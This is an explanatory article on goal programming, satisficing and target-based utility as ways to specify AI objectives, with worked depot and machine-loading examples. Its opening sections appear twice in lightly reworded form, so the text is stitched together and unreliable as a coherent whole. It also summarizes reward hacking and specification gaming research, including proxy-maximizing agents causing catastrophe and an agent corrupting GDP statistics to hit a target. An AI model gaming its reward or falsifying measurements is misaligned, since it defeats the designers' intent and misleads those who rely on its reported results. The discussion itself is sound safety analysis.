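# Goal programming and target-based utility as ways to specify AI objectives

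## What are goal programming and target-based utility, and why consider them for AI?

Goal programming is a method from operations research, the field that applies mathematics to planning and logistics. Its user sets a target for each quantity that matters, such as the cost of a plan or the number of deliveries, and then computes the plan that misses those targets by as little as possible. Target-based utility is a related idea from decision theory, in which the value of an option is the probability that its outcome meets a target. Although neither began as a proposal about AI, both are relevant to it because designers normally give an AI system a single number to maximize, and both theory and experiment link this practice to unwanted behaviour.

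### Objectives to maximize

The theory behind the usual format is expected utility. Each possible outcome O of an action A gets a numerical score, its utility U, and the expected utility of the action is the average of those scores, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × U(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × U(O₂) + …

Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of philosophers' essays, illustrates the formula at a racetrack. A gambler with $10 can keep it, bet it on Toodle-oo (a 20% chance of ending with $50) or bet it on Beetlebaum (a 4% chance of ending with $250). If utility is simply dollars in hand after the race, each of the three options has an expected utility of exactly 10. (Byron's own sums enter a lost bet as minus 10 instead of 0, so not betting comes out ahead.)

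Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by trial and reward, extends this to sequences of decisions. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward after each step. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and the return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. With a language model, the state is the text so far, the policy is the model, and the reward is typically a score for the finished answer.

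That score is where the trouble starts, since designers can rarely write down what they really want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates the true objective, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward that developers build out of human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. A proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the order that the true objective would. Specification gaming is what often follows: the agent finds a policy that scores well on the measure and violates the designer's intent. The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (In that maxim a "target" is anything people push as far as it will go. In goal programming it is a level that counts as good enough, which is nearly the opposite.)

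*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small numerical example in which a model can answer a question in three ways. The proxy reward for each answer is 0.6 times its true acceptability plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature that the scoring model happens to score highly.

| Answer | How often the model gives it before optimization | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Proxy reward |
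|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so anyone who checked it against ordinary output would find it informative. Average acceptability is about 0.74 before optimization but drops to 0.4 under a policy that maximizes the proxy, because that policy always gives answer C.

Proxy and true rewards also separate in real training runs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy built from surface features. Over roughly 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the optimization was more wasted than harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that pushing further against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a better one, in experiments summarized in the textbook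 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports an analysis in which the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. As very large errors become more common relative to very large differences in true value, the link between proxy and goal under hard optimization first disappears and then turns negative.

This problem gets worse as agents become more capable. No amount of proxy reward is enough for a maximizer, so it will give up anything the proxy leaves out to gain one more unit of what the proxy counts, and a more capable agent can give up more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, within its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes expected proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. A policy with no information about the designer's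 wishes would do better. The paper also proves "Goldilocks' law", which says that even a crude proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capability is suitably limited. These results suggest writing a far better proxy or building a weaker agent. Because they cover only maximizers, they leave open the option of keeping the imperfect measures but no longer maximizing them.

### Goals that may be missed

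Operations researchers arrived at that format for reasons unrelated to runaway optimization. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955), in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, wanted a formula for executive pay in a division of General Electric. The usual tool would have been least-squares regression, which fits a formula to data by minimizing the sum of squared errors. But González-Pachón and Romero (2010) recount in *Goal Programming* that classical regression could not handle the requirements the formula had to meet, which were fixed in advance and included conditions on the signs of its coefficients.

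So the three turned to linear programming, which finds the best values of many quantities at once when the objective and all the constraints are linear. They minimized the sum of the absolute errors. An absolute value is not linear, so they split each error into two non-negative quantities, a shortfall and an excess. Suppose the formula gives $48,000 for a post that pays $50,000. The shortfall is $2,000 and the excess is 0, so 48,000 + 2,000 − 0 = 50,000. A shortfall of $3,000 and an excess of $1,000 would also satisfy the equation, but they add up to more, so minimizing the sum rules them out. The shortfall and excess are called deviation variables, and every later goal programme contains them.

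The term "goal programming" first appeared in an appendix to Charnes and Cooper's 1961 textbook. In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations* (1975), they dated the idea itself to around 1952 and joked about a "10-year rule" because of the gap. As González-Pachón and Romero point out, the appendix deals with linear programmes that have no solution because their constraints contradict one another, not with a decision-maker who has several goals. It uses deviation variables to find a compromise.

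At about the same time, the engineer James Ignizio used goal programming to plan the deployment of the antenna system for the Saturn/Apollo moon landing mission. The problem had several goals, non-linear functions and variables limited to whole numbers, and the method produced solutions that engineers could implement. Goal programming was not widely adopted until the 1970s. Charnes and Cooper attribute its adoption mainly to public agencies, which rarely have one thing to maximize. In one of their examples, the US Coast Guard had to decide what share of oil transfers between ships and shore to monitor. The model treated anything from 20% to 40% as equally good and penalized departures on either side, based partly on an estimated relation between monitoring and spills and partly on the managers' judgment. Charnes and Cooper intended the method for this kind of job and called it a "work horse".

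What the format changes is easiest to see next to its neighbours. Take a delivery firm:

- A legal limit on drivers' hours is a hard constraint. Any plan that breaks it is out, however good it is otherwise, and if no plan satisfies all the constraints there is no answer at all.
- "Deliver 100 parcels a day" can be a goal. A plan that delivers 90 stays in the running and pays a penalty for the missing 10. A plan that delivers 130 pays nothing and gains nothing over one that delivers 100.
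- "Deliver as many parcels as possible" is an objective to maximize. The 131st parcel is always worth something, and no number is enough.

The designer decides which deviations from a target are unwanted. For parcels, only a shortfall is unwanted. For cost, only an excess is, and for the temperature of a vaccine shipment, both are. A formula called the achievement function combines the unwanted deviations. Goal programmers minimize their weighted sum, minimize them in strict order of priority, or minimize the largest one.

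A goal programme is indifferent to improvements beyond the target, so it can select a plan that delivers 100 parcels at the target cost when another would deliver 130 for the same money. Economists usually insist on Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every attribute and better on one, but a plain goal programme does not guarantee this. A goal programme also still optimizes, because it searches for the smallest possible value of the achievement function. When the targets are out of reach, it pushes towards them as hard as any maximizer would.

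### Settling for good enough

González-Pachón and Romero find the philosophical basis of modern goal programming in the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organizations make decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that nobody facing a complex choice carries out the calculations that expected utility requires, and he offered a simpler scheme. Outcomes score 1 if they are satisfactory and 0 if they are not, and the decision-maker looks for an action whose possible outcomes all score 1. Someone selling a house, for example, might count any price from $15,000 up as satisfactory. One objection is that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied, among other things, that a threshold is a workable rule when offers come one at a time, as they often do, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

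The saving in effort can be enormous. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes the general procedure, which he had named satisficing. The decision-maker forms an aspiration about how good an option should be, searches, and stops at the first option that reaches it. The aspiration changes with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. Simon says a decision-maker can also satisfice by computing a true optimum for a simplified model of the world. Many practical uses of goal programming work this way, finding an exact minimum for a model that everyone knows is rough.

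Simon's argument rests on scarce computation, so it is weaker for AI systems with a great deal of computing power, which have less reason to stop searching early. Byron also sets out a philosophical objection. If a drinker prefers the Zinfandel to the Shiraz, all things considered, and both bottles are on the table, it is hard to see how it could be rational to open the Shiraz just because it is satisfactory. I think most readers will find this a strong objection when the drinker's preferences are complete.

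## What are goal programming and target-based utility, and why consider them for AI?

Goal programming is a method from operations research, the field that applies mathematics to planning and logistics. The user sets a target for each quantity that matters, such as cost or the number of deliveries, and then computes the plan that misses those targets by as little as possible. Target-based utility, a related idea from decision theory, defines the value of an option as the probability that its outcome meets a target. These ideas are relevant to AI because designers normally give an AI system a single number to maximise, and both theory and experiment link this approach to unwanted behaviour.

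### Objectives to maximize

The theory behind the usual format is expected utility. Each possible outcome O of an action A gets a numerical score, its utility U, and the expected utility of the action is the average of those scores, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × U(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × U(O₂) + …

Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of philosophers' essays, illustrates the formula at a racetrack. A gambler with $10 can keep it, bet it on Toodle-oo (a 20% chance of ending with $50) or bet it on Beetlebaum (a 4% chance of ending with $250). If utility is simply dollars in hand after the race, each of the three options has an expected utility of exactly 10. (Byron's own sums enter a lost bet as minus 10 instead of 0, so not betting comes out ahead.)

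Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by trial and reward, extends this to sequences of decisions. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward after each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and the return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. With a language model, the state is the text so far, the policy is the model, and the reward is typically a score for the finished answer.

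That score is where the trouble starts, since designers can rarely write down what they really want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates the true objective, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward that developers build out of human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. A proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the order that the true objective would. Specification gaming is what often follows: the agent finds a policy that scores well on the measure and violates the designer's intent. The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (In that maxim a "target" is anything people push as far as it will go. In goal programming it is a level that counts as good enough.)

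*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small numerical example. A model can answer a question in three ways. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the answer's true acceptability plus 0.4 times its score on an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | Frequency before optimization | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
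| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so anyone who checked it against ordinary output would find it informative. Average acceptability falls from about 0.74 before optimization to 0.4 under a policy that maximizes the proxy, because that policy always gives answer C.

Proxy and goal have also diverged in real training runs. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 reward calculations while the true reward stayed near zero, so the optimization was more wasted than harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose work the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes, found that optimizing further against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a better one. Which of the two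 happens depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, according to an analysis reported in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). As very large errors become more common relative to very large differences in true value, the relationship between proxy and goal under hard optimization first weakens to nothing and then turns negative.

An agent that maximizes a proxy will trade away anything the proxy leaves out for one more unit of what it measures, and a more capable agent can make more such trades. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes expected proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. The agent would do better with no information about the designer's wishes. A companion result, "Goldilocks' law", shows that even a crude proxy can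 improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A designer could therefore write a far better proxy or build a weaker agent. Targets offer another option, in which the designer keeps the imperfect measures but has the agent aim for set levels of them instead of maximizing them.

### Goals that may be missed

Operations researchers arrived at that format for reasons unrelated to runaway optimization. In *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955) wanted a formula for executive pay in a division of General Electric. The usual tool would have been least-squares regression, which fits a formula to data by minimizing the sum of squared errors. But the formula had to meet requirements fixed in advance, including conditions on the signs of its coefficients. Classical regression could not handle these requirements,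 according to *Goal Programming* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2010).

So the three turned to linear programming, a technique for finding the best values of many quantities at once when the objective and all the constraints are linear. They minimized the sum of the absolute errors. An absolute value is not linear, so they split each error into two non-negative quantities, a shortfall and an excess. Suppose the formula gives $48,000 for a post that pays $50,000. The shortfall is $2,000 and the excess is $0, so 48,000 + 2,000 − 0 = 50,000. A shortfall of $3,000 and an excess of $1,000 would also satisfy the equation, but their sum is larger, so the minimization rules them out. Goal programming still uses these quantities, which are called deviation variables.

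In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) date the idea to around 1952. They joke about a "10-year rule" because the term "goal programming" first appeared in an appendix to their 1961 textbook. As González-Pachón and Romero point out, that appendix covers how to find a compromise when a linear programme has no solution because its constraints contradict one another. Oddly, it does not deal with a decision-maker who has several goals.

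In the early 1960s, the engineer James Ignizio had to deploy the antenna system for the Saturn/Apollo moon landing mission, a problem with several goals, non-linear functions and variables that could take only whole-number values. Formulating it as a goal program gave Ignizio solutions that could be put into practice. Goal programming became widely used only in the 1970s. Charnes and Cooper attribute its spread mainly to the growth of management science in public agencies, which normally have multiple objectives. In one of their examples, the US Coast Guard had to decide what share of oil transfers between ships and shore to monitor. The model set a goal of 20% to 40% and penalized values outside that range. The penalties reflected partly an estimated relation between monitoring and spills, and partly the managers' judgment.

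A delivery firm shows how a goal differs from the things it resembles:

- A legal limit on drivers' hours is a hard constraint. Any plan that breaks it is out, however good it is otherwise, and if no plan satisfies all the constraints there is no answer at all.
- "Deliver 100 parcels a day" can be a goal. A plan that delivers 90 stays in the running and pays a penalty for the missing 10. A plan that delivers 130 gains nothing over one that delivers 100.
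- "Deliver as many parcels as possible" is an objective to maximize. The 131st parcel is always worth something.

The designer decides which deviations from each target are unwanted. A delivery service might want to avoid only a shortfall in parcels, only an excess in cost, and deviations in either direction in the temperature of a vaccine shipment. An achievement function then combines the unwanted deviations, and the programme minimizes their weighted sum, the largest of them, or each in strict order of priority.

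Because a goal programme is indifferent to gains above the target, it may settle on a plan that delivers 100 parcels when another would deliver 130 for the same money. The 100-parcel plan is then not Pareto-efficient, meaning that an alternative matches it on every attribute and beats it on at least one. A goal programme still optimizes, though. It searches for the smallest value of the achievement function, and any progress towards an unmet target counts.

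### Settling for good enough

González-Pachón and Romero trace the philosophical basis of modern goal programming to Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organizations make decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices carry out the calculations that expected utility requires, and he proposed a simpler scheme. Outcomes score 1 if they are satisfactory and 0 if they are not, and the decision-maker looks for an action whose possible outcomes all score 1. For example, someone selling a house might count any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon considered the objection that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. One of his replies was that offers may come one at a time, and a threshold is a workable rule if the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next.

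This can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ continuations. In each of two test positions, a search that looked for clearly won positions and checked only the lines of play relevant to them had to examine fewer than 100.

Simon called this kind of choice satisficing. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes it as a procedure in which the chooser forms an aspiration about how good an option should be, searches, and stops at the first option that reaches it. The aspiration changes with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. Simon also counts it as satisficing to compute a true optimum for a simplified model of the world. Much practical goal programming looks like this, since it finds an exact minimum for a model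 known to be rough.

Simon's case for satisficing rests on scarce information and computation, so a system with a great deal of computing power has less reason to stop early. Byron raises a further difficulty by asking how a drinker who prefers the Zinfandel, all things considered, could rationally open the Shiraz just because it is satisfactory, when both bottles are available. This objection applies when the preference already includes every reason for choosing. A proxy reward omits things the designer cares about, so stopping short of its maximum can be sensible even when computation is plentiful.

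### Targets under uncertainty

Simon's rule is to choose an action that guarantees a satisfactory outcome, but often no such action exists. Target-based utility extends the rule to these cases. If a satisfactory outcome scores 1 and any other scores 0, an option's expected score is its probability of meeting the target. At Byron's racetrack, the three options tie on expected money but differ in their chances of meeting a target. If the gambler needs $10 after the race, keeping the money succeeds for certain, betting on Toodle-oo succeeds with probability 0.2, and betting on Beetlebaum succeeds with probability 0.04. If the gambler needs $100, only the bet on Beetlebaum can succeed. The target may itself be uncertain, as when a bidder must beat a rival's sealed offer, and an option's value is then its probability of reaching the actual target. With the right kind of uncertainty about the target,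 this method ranks options exactly as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would, so an agent described as pursuing a target may still be maximizing expected utility.

SatisfIA, an AI safety project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, goes further by designing agents whose goals are acceptable ranges rather than quantities to maximize. In its example, an AI system that manages the climate would be told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, instead of being given a complicated function of temperature and GDP to maximize. Meeting these goals is easier than finding a maximum, and the agent can use the remaining freedom to choose a safer way of meeting them. The project distinguishes this from satisficing, which it describes as keeping a "more is better" function but stopping short of the maximum. The distinction is real,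 but temperature and GDP are still measurements, and an agent could bring a GDP figure into range by corrupting the statistics. The safety of the approach therefore depends heavily on how the agent chooses among the ways of meeting its goals.

The three answers in the table above show how much it matters how a system chooses among answers that meet a target. Suppose the objective changes from "maximize the proxy reward" to "reach a proxy reward of 0.6". Answers A and C both pass. If the system chooses between them in proportion to how often the original model gave them, it will pick A 96% of the time, and average acceptability will be 0.88, higher than before any optimization. If it breaks the tie in favour of the higher score, it will pick C, as the maximizer did. The example leaves open whether changing the format of the objective changes what a capable optimizer does.

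## How does a goal programme turn targets into a choice?

An AI agent schedules the work of a parcel depot. The operator wants at least 100 deliveries a day, at most 2 near misses a month (incidents that almost hurt someone) and at most 50 units of energy. Five plans are available:

| Plan | Deliveries | Near misses | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 2 | 50 |
| C | 130 | 5 | 48 |
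| D | 96 | 2 | 54 |
| E | 100 | 1 | 60 |

An agent that maximizes deliveries picks C, because its objective doesn't count near misses. An agent that treats the three targets as hard constraints can't pick any plan, because every plan breaks at least one of them. A goal programme can rank all five plans, but the ranking depends on how the designer scales and combines the amounts by which plans miss the targets. The standard variants produce different rankings even with only three goals.

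### From targets to deviations

The designer starts by writing one equation for each goal:

f(x) + n − p = t

Here x is the decision (in the depot, the choice of plan), f(x) is the resulting level of the attribute, t is the target, and n and p are the shortfall and the excess. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, writes them as n = max(t − f(x), 0) and p = max(f(x) − t, 0). For plan C the equations are:

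- Deliveries: 130 + 0 − 30 = 100
- Near misses: 5 + 0 − 3 = 2
- Energy: 48 + 2 − 0 = 50

An "at least" goal penalizes n, an "at most" goal penalizes p, and an "exactly" goal penalizes both. Plan C therefore has only one unwanted deviation, its 3 extra near misses.

Sometimes no single level is the right one. A vaccine shipment might have to stay between 2 °C and 8 °C, with every temperature in between equally good. An interval goal handles this with two equations, one for the lower end a and one for the upper end b:

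f(x) + n₁ − p₁ = a

f(x) + n₂ − p₂ = b

The programme penalizes only n₁, the shortfall below the lower end, and p₂, the excess above the upper end. At 5 °C both are zero, and at 10 °C p₂ is 2. An "at least" goal is already an interval with no upper end, so setting both ends is useful mainly when too little and too much are both bad.

Any plan at all can satisfy these equations, since the deviations take up whatever gap remains. A plan is ruled out only by the hard constraints that the designer chooses to keep. Charnes and Cooper's original example, which González-Pachón and Romero reproduce, was a small machine-loading problem with four requirements that no solution could meet together:

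- 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12
- 5x₁ ≤ 10
- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8
- −x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4

The first two constraints remain constraints, and the other two become goals. If only shortfalls count, the best solution is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6, which meets the second goal and misses the first by 2.

Such impossible combinations are common in practice. *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (Aguilera Moreno, 2026) presents a planner that chooses whole servings of food to match targets for calories, protein, carbohydrates and fat. When the nutrient targets were hard constraints, the solver returned no meal for 51.9% of the test problems. The goal programme returned a meal every time, with the smallest miss the solver could find, but that meal could still be a poor one.

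### Putting the deviations on one scale

Simply adding up the unwanted deviations leads to a bad choice in the depot. The deviations total 10 units each for A, B and E, 8 for D and 3 for C. Minimizing the sum therefore selects C, as the delivery maximizer did, because a near miss adds no more to the sum than an undelivered parcel.

González-Pachón and Romero give two reasons for rescaling deviations before combining them. The goals usually have different units, and even when the units agree, goals with large targets tend to dominate. The usual remedy is to divide each deviation by its target, which turns it into a percentage:

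| Plan | Deliveries short | Near misses over | Energy over | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 150% | 0% | 150% | 150% |
| D | 4% | 0% | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

C now comes last by a wide margin. Dividing by the targets also matters in Aguilera Moreno's planner, where a meal might have targets of 600 kilocalories and 45 grams of protein. The division makes a one-gram error in protein count about 13 times as much as a one-kilocalorie error. Without it, the solver would favour the calorie target over all the others.

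But percentages give each unit of deviation more weight when the target is small. The near-miss target is only 2, so one extra near miss adds 50 percentage points to the sum, as much as 50 undelivered parcels. The operator might well agree with that trade-off, but it comes from the division, not from anyone's judgment about safety. If the target were zero near misses, the division would be impossible. Aguilera Moreno gets around this by dividing by 1 whenever the target is smaller than 1. Each near miss at the depot would then add 100 points, and plan E, with only one near miss, would have the lowest sum.

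Scaling deviations is more complicated when the target is a range. In *Bi-objective goal programming for balancing costs vs. nutritional adequacy*, Koenen, Balvert and Fleuren (2022) model diets in which nutrients can have both a minimum and a maximum, and divide each deviation by the limit it violates. They point out that this penalizes a deficiency more than an equal excess, because the lower limit is the smaller number. That may be reasonable for iron, but it would not make sense for the vaccine shipment, because the penalties would depend on the temperature scale. One degree Celsius too cold is 50% of the lower limit and one degree too warm is 12.5% of the upper limit, while in Fahrenheit the same two errors are about 5% and 4%. Dividing both deviations by the width of the range avoids this problem.

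Another common method divides each deviation by the largest one that any available plan produces, so that every scaled deviation falls between 0 and 1. For the depot, the divisors are 10 parcels, 3 near misses and 10 units of energy. The scaled deviations then sum to 0.8 for D and 1 for every other plan. So the unscaled sum selects C, percentages select B and this scale selects D, even though the targets and their stated importance are the same in all three cases.

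Designers can also hide a scaling decision inside a weight. *The double role of the weight factor in the goal programming model* (2004) explains that a weight both converts deviations to a common unit and expresses how much each goal matters. I would keep these two roles separate in an AI objective, because someone may later need to find out why the system accepted a particular risk.

### Adding up the misses

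Once every deviation is on a common scale, the formulas are short. Write dᵢ for the penalty on goal i:

dᵢ = (uᵢnᵢ + vᵢpᵢ) / kᵢ

The constant kᵢ does the scaling, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights on falling short and going over. A deviation that nobody minds gets a weight of zero. Weighted goal programming then minimizes the sum of the penalties over all q goals, subject to any hard constraints:

minimize d₁ + d₂ + … + d_q

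With equal weights and percentage deviations, the goal programme selects plan B for the depot. Plan B has the lowest total deviation, at 10%, compared with 12% for D, 20% each for A and E, and 150% for C.

In this variant, a large enough improvement on one goal can make up for any miss on another. B delivers 10 parcels too few but still ranks first because the alternatives use too much energy. Improvements beyond a target don't count, so no number of deliveries above 100 can offset C's near misses. This is the main difference from a plain weighted score of deliveries, safety and energy.

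The choice depends on the relative weights. If a percentage point of missing deliveries counts r times as much as a point of excess energy, B wins while r is below 4/3, D wins between 4/3 and 3, and A and E win above 3. An operator who thinks deliveries matter "somewhat more" than energy therefore needs to be more precise to determine the choice. When the other two weights are equal, C wins only if a point on near misses counts for less than a fifteenth of a point on either of the others. *An investigation of goal programming parameter sensitivity* finds that sensitivity to the weights varies considerably between standard models, so there is no general rule for how carefully they must be chosen.

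The formula also adds the same penalty for each further point of deviation, however far the result already is from the target. González-Pachón and Romero call this a very strong assumption. The tenth missing parcel may cause more trouble than the first, for example if a contract allows small shortfalls. A designer can instead increase the penalty per point as the deviation grows. If every point beyond the first five counted triple, B's penalty would rise to 20 and D's to 18, and the depot would switch to D.

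### Strict priorities

Some operators would refuse to exchange near misses for parcels at any rate. Lexicographic goal programming lets them put the goals in order, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only to separate words that begin alike. If h₁ is the sum of the penalties at the top priority level, h₂ the sum at the next level, and so on, the programme computes

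lexicographic minimum of [h₁, h₂, …, h_L]

A level may contain one or more goals, and weights set the trade-offs between goals on the same level. Charnes and Cooper express the ordering of levels with "preemptive" weights, each so large that no multiple of a lower level's weight can equal it. No ordinary number has that property, so in practice software solves a series of problems. It minimizes the top level's penalty, adds a constraint that keeps the penalty from rising above that minimum, and moves on to the next level.

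With the order near misses, deliveries, energy, the depot's plans drop out as follows:

1. Near misses: A, B, D and E all stay within 2. C goes over and is out.
2. Deliveries: A and E reach 100. B and D fall short and are out.
3. Energy: A and E both use 60 units, 10 too many, so they remain tied.

The tie is a defect because E has one near miss fewer than A and is otherwise identical, so A is not Pareto-efficient. It arises because the top goal is to have at most 2 near misses, not to have as few as possible. Setting the goal this way also gives the lower goals some influence. If the first step minimized near misses, only E would remain, and deliveries and energy would play no part.

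Under this ordering, no improvement at a lower level can make up for a loss at a higher one. D is only four parcels short, but it ranks below A, and would still do so if A used 600 units of energy. Putting energy straight after near misses selects B, while putting deliveries first and energy second selects C. None of the six possible orders selects D, because D misses two targets slightly, and at each of those levels some plan still under consideration misses by less.

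McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Multi-Objective Programming*, show the procedure on a chair factory with goals for both profit and idle time. In order of priority, the goals are a profit of at least $9,000, at least 30 hours of idle labour, at least 25 hours of idle lathe time and a profit of at least $9,500. After the labour step, profit is $9,482 and idle lathe time is about 21 hours short of its goal. The lathe step cuts that shortfall to about 4 hours and reduces profit to exactly $9,000, the minimum set by the top goal. The $9,500 goal then has no effect, as can easily happen with a low priority, because profit cannot rise without hurting a higher goal.

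Early users nevertheless preferred lexicographic goal programming. Jones and Tamiz (2010), in *Goal Programming Variants*, report that 75% of application papers before 1990 used it rather than weighted goal programming, and 59% did between 1990 and 2000. They attribute the decline to the flexibility of weights, to decision-makers' growing wish to compare goals directly, and perhaps to faster computers. McCarl and Spreen also favour weights, because they think people are generally willing to make trade-offs at the margin. Strict order is easier to justify where people resist such comparisons for ethical or political reasons, as in Jones and Tamiz's example of lives and money.

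### Limiting the worst miss

A low total can conceal one very bad result. Chebyshev goal programming, which Flavell introduced in 1976, minimizes the largest penalty instead:

minimize D, subject to dᵢ ≤ D for every goal i

The variable D can't be smaller than any of the penalties, so minimising it minimises the largest penalty. In the depot example, this selects plan D, whose worst miss is 8%, over plan B, whose worst miss is 10%. Plan D uses more energy than B and misses two targets instead of one, but neither difference affects the choice. Under this formula, improving a goal has no value unless that goal is the one furthest from its target.

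Jones and Tamiz think this balance would suit decisions with several parties who each care about different goals, although their surveys found little practical use of it. *An Efficient Application of Goal Programming to Tackle Multiobjective Problems* (2025), which applies the method to vehicle routing, warns that a goal with an over-optimistic target becomes a bottleneck, because the search concentrates on it alone. Suppose the depot's operator asked for at most 15 units of energy. Energy would then be the largest miss under every plan, so the formula would choose C, which uses the least energy, despite the safety problem of its five near misses.

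Extended goal programming mixes the largest miss with the total:

minimize (1 − λ)D + λ(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_q)

The designer picks λ between 0, which gives the Chebyshev variant, and 1, which gives the weighted one. In the depot, plan B scores 10 at any λ, and plan D scores 8 + 4λ. D wins when λ is below one half and B wins when it is above.

Mixing can also turn up plans that neither pure variant would find. Vitoriano and Romero (1999), in *Extended interval goal programming*, solved a problem with three goals, each with a penalty that grows steeper further from the target:

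| Formula | Total penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 23.58 | 21.71 |
| Mixed, λ from about 0.4 to 0.8 | 26.50 | 10.00 |
| Mixed, λ from about 0.15 to 0.4 | 26.71 | 9.86 |
| Chebyshev | 28.63 | 9.55 |

The weighted solution puts nearly all of its penalty on one goal. Moving to a mixed solution adds about 3 points to the total penalty but cuts the worst miss by more than half. Moving from there to the Chebyshev solution adds another 2 points and reduces the worst miss by less than half a point. For most purposes, one of the mixed solutions seems the sensible choice, and a designer who tried only the two pure variants would not have found it.

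Jones and Wall (2015), in *An extended goal programming model for site selection*, add a penalty for the number of goals missed and another for departing from the decision-maker's stated comparisons between goals. Their example is a hypothetical choice among nine proposed zones for British offshore wind farms, with eight goals covering electricity in each season, cost, and the effects on fishing, leisure and the environment. Counting missed goals makes sense when missing a target narrowly is as bad as missing it widely, as with a pass mark. In the depot it would be a poor guide on its own. A, B, C and E each miss one target and D misses two, so counting misses would rule out D, the plan with the smallest worst miss, and rank C's five near misses level with B's ten undelivered parcels.

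## What weaknesses did decades of use reveal?

At the depot, plans A and E tie under all three classic variants of goal programming, even though E has one fewer near miss and is otherwise identical, so an operator could be given the worse plan. Specialists in optimization criticized this flaw, and in the 1980s it became a serious argument against the method. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, call it the most serious weakness of goal programming as a way to handle several objectives. Users also had trouble with the scales, weights and targets they had to supply, and that problem has proved harder to fix.

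### Free improvements left unused

Ogryczak and Lahoda remark that people who set attainable targets get exactly what they asked for, even when they could have had something better. Their example shows that people can still miss a better result when they ask for more than any plan can achieve.

Goal programming can rate a solution as optimal when another is plainly better, because one target is impossible and another is too easy. Suppose a user wants to minimize a cost x₁ and a delay x₂, where each must be at least 1 and their sum at least 3. The user sets targets of at most 0 for the cost and at most 3 for the delay, so no solution meets both. The points (1, 3) and (1, 2) both exceed the cost target by 1 and meet the delay target. The second point beats the delay target by 1, but goal programming gives no credit for that. The point (1, 3) is therefore optimal under the weighted, lexicographic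 and Chebyshev variants, for any non-negative weights, even though (1, 2) has the same cost and a shorter delay.

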